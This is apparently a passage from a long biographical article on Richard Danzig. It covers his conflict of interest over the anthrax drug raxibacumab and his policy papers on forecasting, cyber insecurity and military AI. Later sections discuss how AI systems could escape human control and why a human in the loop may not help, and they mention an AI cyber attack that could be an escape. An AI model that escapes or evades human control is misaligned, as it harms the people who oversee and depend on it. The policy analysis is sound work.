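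This casts some doubt on the 2003 report's confident conclusions. If a rich organisation with years to work could not do the basics, it is harder to believe that terrorists could easily produce something more advanced. But one group's failure is weak evidence about what others could do. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult's leaders. A group with more skilled biologists and the same persistence might do better.

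### Human Genome Sciences and raxibacumab

On 24 May 2001, four months after he left the Navy Department, Danzig joined the board of Human Genome Sciences, a Maryland biotechnology company that had yet to sell a product. Its chief executive, William Haseltine, said Danzig's experience in government would "serve us well". After the anthrax letters, the company searched its experimental compounds for one that might treat the disease and chose an antitoxin it later named raxibacumab. Danzig encouraged the work. He told Willman he had said to the board in 2002 that the drug would be good for both the public and the company.

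The federal government was the drug's one likely customer, and in May 2003 Haseltine told a House committee that the company needed a federal commitment to buy before it could go further. Danzig's report came out three months later. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, under which the health department can promise to buy a drug up to eight years before it expects delivery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. The Secretary of Homeland Security must first certify that the threat is real. Tom Ridge did so for anthrax in 2004, on the advice of senior official John Vitko and his staff, and Michael Chertoff added anthrax resistant to several drugs in 2006. Vitko often turned to Danzig for advice and had read the 2003 report closely. From 2006 the two men also sat on a panel that gave confidential assessments of gaps in the country's biological defences.

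The government ordered 20,000 doses of raxibacumab in June 2006 and 45,000 more in July 2009, for $334 million in all. HHS (2006), the health department's announcement, gives the price of the first order as $165,205,217, while Willman gives $174 million. The Congressional Research Service's total includes $8 million for extra studies to support the drug's approval, which probably explains most of the difference.

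In May 2013 Willman described Danzig's roles as government adviser and company director in the Los Angeles Times. Danzig had stayed on the board until August 2012, when GlaxoSmithKline bought the company for $3.6 billion. A pay consultant who reviewed the company's filings for the newspaper found that Danzig had received at least $1,054,255 over eleven years, nearly half of it from stock options. Willman found seven papers on bioterrorism that Danzig had written since 2001, only one of which disclosed his connection to the company. Vitko and five other current or former officials whom Danzig had advised said they had not known about the connection. Russell, who had attended the seminars, called it "a horrible conflict of interest". But one former Bush administration official said Danzig had told him about the board seat and the drug at their first meeting.

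Danzig replied that he had acted properly. He had listed the directorship on his annual disclosure forms. Of the seven papers, only the 2003 report, the most important for this dispute, mentioned it. A footnote there said that he had encouraged the company's work on an antitoxin and that other suppliers could provide one. He said he had advised officials on the threat and on general policy, but had never lobbied them to buy raxibacumab. "My view was I'm not going to get involved in selling that," he told Willman. But he did not think that a seat on a company's board obliged him to keep quiet about a danger he believed in. He said he would have mentioned the connection if he had thought it might lead someone to discount his views.

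Federal law bars consultants from advising the government on matters in which they, or a company on whose board they sit, have a financial interest. A contract with Human Genome Sciences would plainly be such a matter, but it is much less clear that a seminar on what terrorists might do would be. Willman describes no occasion when Danzig asked an official to buy the drug. CBS News' *U.S. gov't anthrax adviser was on drugmaker's board* goes beyond this evidence when it credits him with successfully suggesting a stockpile of raxibacumab by name.

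The 2003 report is also less favourable to the company than the article makes it seem. Willman quotes Danzig as writing that an antitoxin "could be invaluable", but in the report the phrase refers to all three kinds of new drug, two of which would have competed with raxibacumab. The government also wanted more than one antitoxin, and in July 2006 it ordered 10,000 doses of a rival product from the Canadian company Cangene for $144 million.

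Danzig's case is weakest on disclosure. In his footnote he wrote that he did not believe money had distorted his views, but that "readers will want to make their own determination". The officials at his seminars had the same reason to judge for themselves, but most of those Willman asked had not been able to. The forms did not help them because they were confidential. Danzig decided for his listeners whether the connection might matter to them, and Russell's reaction suggests that he judged wrongly. He could easily have mentioned the connection in a sentence at the start of each meeting.

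### Was resistant anthrax a real threat?

Danzig's advice also drew scientific criticism, separate from the conflict of interest. Paul Keim, a geneticist and anthrax expert at Northern Arizona University, rejected the claim that a resistant strain would be easy to make. He called it "not a trivial endeavor" and thought it beyond even someone with graduate training. His research also suggested that altering the germ in this way would usually make it less dangerous, a possibility Danzig had conceded in a footnote. American intelligence agencies have never established that any country or terrorist group has made such a weapon.

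Danzig, a lawyer, said he had relied on people with more technical skill than his own. One of them was Robert Kadlec, a physician who advised the Bush White House on bioterrorism and who confirmed that he and others had shared the concern. Vitko defended the 2006 certification as an attempt to anticipate how the threat might change. That is a reasonable basis for some precautions, but it doesn't support the words "quite easy". Keim, who had worked on the organism, is the better authority on that point, and the Aum Shinrikyo study gives his view some indirect support.

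Danzig also argued that some patients would come to hospital too late for antibiotics alone, so an antitoxin could still be worth having even if Keim is right. The Food and Drug Administration approved raxibacumab in December 2012 mainly for use with antibiotics, which fits this argument better than the one about resistance. It is uncertain how well the drug would work, because researchers cannot ethically infect people with anthrax and so tested its effectiveness only on animals. None of those tests used a resistant strain.

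### The stockpile after 2013

No agency appears to have published a finding on whether Danzig broke the conflict-of-interest law, and he continued to advise the government. The government also kept buying the drug. The existing doses were due to expire by 2015, and in September 2013, four months after Willman's article, the health department ordered 60,000 more from GlaxoSmithKline for about $196 million, according to BioCentury's *BARDA awards up to $222M for anthrax and GI ARS* (2013). That order, placed after Danzig had left the board, brought total orders to roughly $530 million.

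Emergent BioSolutions later took over the drug from GlaxoSmithKline, along with a federal supply contract that BioWorld valued at up to $130 million. In December 2025 the company won approval to make the drug at a plant in Winnipeg. Emergent BioSolutions (2025) noted that the evidence for the drug's effectiveness still came only from animals. The company's 2025 annual report lists new federal contract actions for several other products but none for raxibacumab, so it is unclear whether the government is still replacing doses as they expire.

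## Writing on prediction, cyber security and artificial intelligence

Between 2011 and 2025 Danzig wrote several long papers about technology that governments cannot foresee or fully control. CNAS published three of them, the first while he was its chair. He first wrote about buying weapons for wars nobody can predict, and by the end he was urging the Pentagon to adopt AI before its rivals did.

### Preparing for forecasts to fail

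When Danzig took up the subject of prediction, American law required the Pentagon to produce a twenty-year forecast of the security environment every four years. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), he argued that forecasts this far ahead will usually be wrong, however good the forecasters become. He still wanted officials to make them, but also to choose equipment on the assumption that the forecasts would be wrong.

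Danzig set out ten propositions, five of which explain why prediction fails. People habitually make predictions, and they always want more than anyone can supply. An adviser who learns that a country will probably build a nuclear weapon immediately asks when, how many and how reliable. The Pentagon is especially prone to this habit because it spent the Cold War preparing for a Soviet opponent that was slow and fairly predictable. Over decades, too many things change at once for anyone to foresee the result. Planning for several possible futures helps, but planners still have to choose which ones.

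Danzig's best evidence was a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics over fifteen years. Tetlock found little sign that expertise improved their forecasts. Danzig also listed events that American planners in 1990 had failed to predict, such as the breakup of the Soviet Union. This list is weaker evidence because it includes only failures, and Danzig himself warned readers against judging Winston Churchill only by his successful predictions.

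The other five propositions are advice:

- make decisions faster, but leave some, such as the choice of software, until late in a programme;
- set up factories that can switch products quickly;
- prefer equipment that can adapt to new tasks;
- build more things to last a short time;
- pay for competing designs, even if some of them fail.

Danzig contrasted two aircraft to show what he meant by adaptable. The B-52 bomber is "essentially a flying box", and the Air Force has used it for weapons and missions its designers could not have imagined. The F-22 fighter does one narrow job extremely well and would have trouble with others.

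Danzig's main example of slow purchasing came from Iraq, where roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of American deaths from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008. The main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them. Critics pointed out that the vehicles tipped over more easily, and service leaders hoped the wars that needed them would be short. Danzig complained about how long it took to resolve these objections, without trying to settle whether they were right. He proposed a second, rapid purchasing system that the Secretary of Defense could use in an emergency.

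Danzig had backed the DD-21 destroyer as Secretary of the Navy. It had many of the faults he later described, because its designers had based it on one view of future war.

His alternative has drawbacks too. Real competition means starting more programmes than the Pentagon can finish, and he expected critics to call the cancelled ones waste. He also acknowledged that the Pentagon had no good method for valuing flexibility, which makes it hard to decide how much performance to give up to make an aircraft adaptable.

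### Giving up some digital power

Danzig expected adaptable equipment to rely more on software, because engineers can change software more easily than hardware. Three years later he examined the danger in that reliance in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (CNAS, July 2014). He explained the title in the abstract of a talk, *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*, writing that digital systems "nourish us, but at the same time they weaken and poison us".

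The features that make cyber technology useful also make it vulnerable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology* explains that letting more people work together on a network also gives intruders more chances to get in. Keeping data in one place makes it more useful, but a single successful attack can steal or corrupt much more of it.

Danzig thought cyber insecurity could not be eliminated, so the government had to decide how much to accept. *White House urged to articulate new standard for vital cybersecurity* (Castelli, 2014) quotes the limit he proposed, which was that weaknesses must never leave the country "unwilling to make a decision or unable to act on a decision" fundamental to its security. The theft of a contractor's files might be serious without crossing that line, but doubt about whether orders would reach the nuclear forces would cross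 it.

He wanted the government to sacrifice some capability for safety in the most important systems. His slides for a 2015 conference, also titled *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, recommend simpler systems with analog and human backups. A system that does less gives an attacker fewer flaws to exploit, and a backup that isn't digital can survive an attack on the software. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have long recommended something similar for power grids and other infrastructure, with engineers identifying the functions that must not fail and redesigning them so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcomes. Danzig chaired an advisory panel at the laboratory by 2017, so its support is not entirely independent.

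Private companies own many vital systems, and they have little reason to give up a convenient connection when most of the benefit of removing it goes to the rest of the country. The Langner Group, a security consultancy that welcomed the report, noted that the government had relied on voluntary participation for more than a decade without measurable success. Danzig wanted his standard to cover some private systems, which would probably mean forcing their owners to give up things they find useful.

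### Superiority and loss of control

Danzig extended the argument to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous weapons in *Technology Roulette* (2018). Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, supported this work with grants of $260,000 and then $400,352.

The United States tries to have better military technology than any possible opponent, partly because it expects superior weapons to deter attacks. Danzig accepted the reasons for this policy but argued that superiority is not the same as security. The technologies are complex, so faults can combine in ways that nobody tested. They are also opaque, so operators often cannot tell why the technology behaves as it does. They are too new for anyone to have much experience with them, and they interact with other systems, including an enemy's. He expected accidents, unintended effects and sabotage, which he called loss of control.

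Deterrence does not solve the problem, because it can discourage attacks but not accidents. Superiority may even make things worse, because other countries usually copy a new technology soon after it appears, and many of them will spend less on safety. More of these systems will then interact with one another. A virus or pathogen that escapes from a rival's laboratory could harm Americans just as much as one from an American laboratory.

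His historical example was the start of the First World War, which he discussed in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*. By 1914 the European powers had combined railways, telegraphs and mass armies into mobilisation plans that nobody had used on such a scale. Each government felt pressure to move before its opponents were ready. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The plans took away choices that leaders wanted, but they were only part of the cause, because the governments also had political reasons for war.

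Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk of losing control, which makes his conclusion hard to weigh. He gives good reasons to expect that risk to rise as new weapons spread, but no way to tell whether the increase is greater than the reduction in the risk of attack from deterrence.

### Why a human in the loop may not help

Pentagon officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, a person who has the final say before a weapon is used. Danzig judged this safeguard to be "of little and declining benefit". The person deciding usually has only the machine's information to rely on. Missile crews, for example, see an incoming missile only as a symbol that a computer has produced from radar data, and they have little to check it against if the computer is wrong.

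Breaking Defense gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot air-defence system mistakenly identified a British jet as hostile, the operators did not override it in time, and both airmen died. The Army then ordered its Patriot batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched the mode back on, and a US Navy pilot was killed.

People also tend to trust machines too much. In *An Irresistible Force Meets a Moveable Object* (2017), an essay on technology and liberal democracy, Danzig cited a small experiment in which people escaping a fire followed a robot even when they could see better routes. He later told ChinaTalk that a president has about thirty minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and depends on satellites and computer models he is unlikely to understand.

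A president might still doubt, on political grounds, that anyone would attack that day. A human check is worth more when the person has time to think and some information that did not come from the machine. This also explains why Danzig could recommend human backups in 2014, since they can do the job with the computer switched off, and dismiss the human in the loop in 2018, since that person depends on the computer for the information they act on.

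He therefore wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start, and the military to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks. Some software could have an off switch, like Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment and was set to shut down after a certain time. Before starting a research programme, officials could use a checklist from the intelligence research agency IARPA. The checklist covers how quickly a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret inventing it if someone stole it.

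The most difficult recommendation was to work with opponents such as Russia and China. Danzig proposed shared controls, joint emergency plans and agreed ways of reporting accidents. He pointed to nuclear arms control, which was slow and imperfect but, in his view, made the world safer. He recognised that AI would be harder to contain because, unlike a nuclear weapon, it could copy itself.

One objection is that a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. Danzig raised this himself in the 2017 essay, when he asked whether American insistence on "a slow and error prone human in the loop" would be a handicap against a country that let AI run its wars. He also quoted Cara LaPointe and Peter Levin, who expected any future military superpower to need superior autonomous systems. Most of his recommendations partly answer the objection because they do not require the United States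 to stop developing anything. But careful design and testing take time, and a rival could accept shared rules and then break them.

### Comparing AI with bureaucracies and markets

Danzig approached the problem of control differently in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He compared AI with bureaucracies and markets, older inventions that process more information than any one person could, rather than with a human mind, as most writers do.

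Bureaucracies, markets and computers all work by simplifying. A bureaucracy reduces a person's life to entries on a form, a market reduces a product to a price, and a computer reduces both to bits. Each then looks for patterns in what is left, without understanding the context. This makes them fast and consistent, but rigid and often baffling to the people they affect. They differ mainly in how they get information. Bureaucracies demand it, markets give people an incentive to reveal it, and machines mostly collect what is available or generate it by simulation.

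Danzig added a comparison in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that bureaucracies have weights, like the numbers inside an AI model that determine how much each input affects the result. An organisation's budgets and promotion rules make some considerations count for more than others, whatever the merits of a particular case. Markets influence individuals in the same way, for example when higher pay draws graduates into investment banking instead of teaching.

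If AI resembles a bureaucracy, testing it once before use is not enough. Danzig suggested treating AI systems like junior officials, whom managers supervise and audit, and either gradually give more responsibility or remove. He also argued that the most immediate danger is what existing bureaucracies and markets will do with AI. A police department or advertising company that already has too much power over people could gain much more.

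The comparison works less well for scale and speed. An official who makes bad decisions affects one office, but a company can run thousands of copies of a faulty model at once. Societies also took centuries to develop auditors, courts and regulators for bureaucracies and markets, and Danzig acknowledged that they would have much less time with AI. His comparison is therefore more helpful for deciding what kind of supervision to build than for judging whether it will be ready in time.

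### The case for moving quickly

In July 2025 RAND published Danzig's *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now*. He warned officials that they urgently needed to prepare for AI's effect on cyber security, and used the case to draw ten propositions about how technology and human decisions shape each other.

AI can find flaws in software, which helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Experts disagree about which side will gain more. Danzig told ChinaTalk that the first country to use the new tools well gains an advantage either way. It can fix its own systems before anyone attacks them, and it can hide ways of attacking inside an opponent's systems and use the threat to deter that opponent. He called this first-mover advantage "significant but perishable", because rivals catch up quickly. However, if AI can speed up the development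 of better AI, he thought the leader might be able to extend its lead, though he found it hard to say how likely this was.

Danzig did not think the Pentagon was ready to use such an advantage. He said it knew about AI and did not need a wake-up call, but did need "to get out of bed". The Army concentrates on land, the Navy on the sea and the Air Force on the air, so nobody with comparable influence argues for cyber security when the department divides up money and promotions. Many of the civilians at Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, come from the National Security Agency for two or three years and then return to careers in intelligence. Officers rotate through in much the same way. Special Operations Command avoided this problem because the services had already trained and promoted specialists for it.

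Danzig wanted more real AI experts in senior posts, a working knowledge of AI among other officers, and closer ties with the companies that make it. He thought change would need determined civilian leaders working with sympathetic officers. Their most useful tool is promotion. If the service Secretaries recommend people for the top ranks who understand AI, ambitious officers will learn about it. Congress could help with money or obstruct the work, but he did not think it could direct it.

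Danzig also objected to waiting for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He was sceptical of the concept and expected AI to advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others. He thought even a very powerful system would have an effect only as organisations learned to use it. In his view, officials who put off decisions until AGI arrived would waste the tools they already had. He compared them to people who thought nuclear weapons would make conventional forces unnecessary.

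Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, told Danzig that he had more often met the opposite mistake. Officials would agree that AI was important and then predict that it might speed up one process by 30 per cent. Danzig accepted this as part of the same problem. The field moved so fast while he was writing the paper that he kept having to change "AI may be capable of this" to "AI already did this". When he had nearly finished, a colleague sent him a paper on a related subject that AI had written in six minutes. Danzig had spent six months on his own paper, which he thought was better but "not in a different league".

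Danzig also worried about who would own the most powerful AI systems. He believed that no private citizen should have an army the government cannot control, and he thought that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be at least as powerful as an army. Its owner could manipulate elections or financial markets. "I don't think the U.S. government can be secondary to anybody," he told ChinaTalk. He compared AI companies with the British East India Company, which eventually had an army twice the size of the British government's.

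Danzig hoped companies would cooperate with the government voluntarily, and expected regulation if they did not. But a government that controls superintelligence could abuse it too. He thought other countries, including allies with their own AI safety institutes, offered some protection, but admitted that he had no satisfying answer to who would restrain the government.

### Do the warnings of 2018 and 2025 fit together?

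In 2018 Danzig warned that the pursuit of superiority increases the risk of losing control, but in 2025 he urged the United States to hurry. He seems to have changed his emphasis, though not necessarily his view. In the earlier paper he treats the speed with which rivals copy technology as a reason for caution, and in the later one as a reason to move first. Hiding attack software in an opponent's systems also creates the kind of opaque interaction he had warned about. The opponent might find the software and think an attack had begun. Or it might start repairing the flaws the software exploits, which would give the attacker a reason to strike before the software became useless.

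There is also a good case that Danzig's views were consistent. He asked the United States to think about safety while it was still designing a system, because fixing problems once people depend on it is very expensive. Officials can't do that if they ignore AI until it is everywhere. He never asked the country to give up technological superiority, and in 2025 he still worried about accidents, including an AI system's cyber attack that nobody could confidently identify as a malfunction, an escape or a deliberate act.

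The two papers are compatible on defence, because repairing American software quickly reduces the damage from both attacks and accidents and gives other countries little reason for alarm. They are harder to reconcile on offence, because a country with a short-lived lead is under pressure to use it. The agreements with rivals that Danzig recommended in 2018 would be most useful for offence, but a government racing to plant attack software will find them hard to negotiate.

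### The first test, in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to ITIF's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*. Anthropic gave it first to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. White's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. This closely resembled the defensive head start Danzig had described, except that a private company decided who got it.

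The head start also looked short-lived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* put China's leading models about three to eight months behind the best American ones. That lead is useful only if defenders can repair their systems before it ends. Kevin Mandia, a cyber security executive quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, expected attackers to have the advantage in the near term. According to ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), experts convened by the National Academies also thought attackers were ahead for now, but thought investment in AI-supported defence could change this.

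The government acted slowly. In 2026 Cyber Command had dedicated funding for AI for the first time, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports. In May President Trump was about to sign an order for a voluntary scheme giving federal agencies and operators of vital infrastructure up to 90 days' early access to new models. He withdrew it hours beforehand, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026). On 2 June he signed a version that reduced the period to 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no other substantive difference between the two. Fear of falling behind had shortened defenders' early access, although Danzig had wanted them to go first because the lead would not last.

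Meanwhile, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude without restriction for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and left it out of contracts, and Anthropic sued, according to C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Danzig had told ChinaTalk that a company working closely with the Pentagon could ask for reassurance about how it would use a model, but the Pentagon refused when Anthropic asked. His view that the government must not be weaker than a private company favours the Pentagon, but he also asked who would restrain the government, which favours Anthropic.
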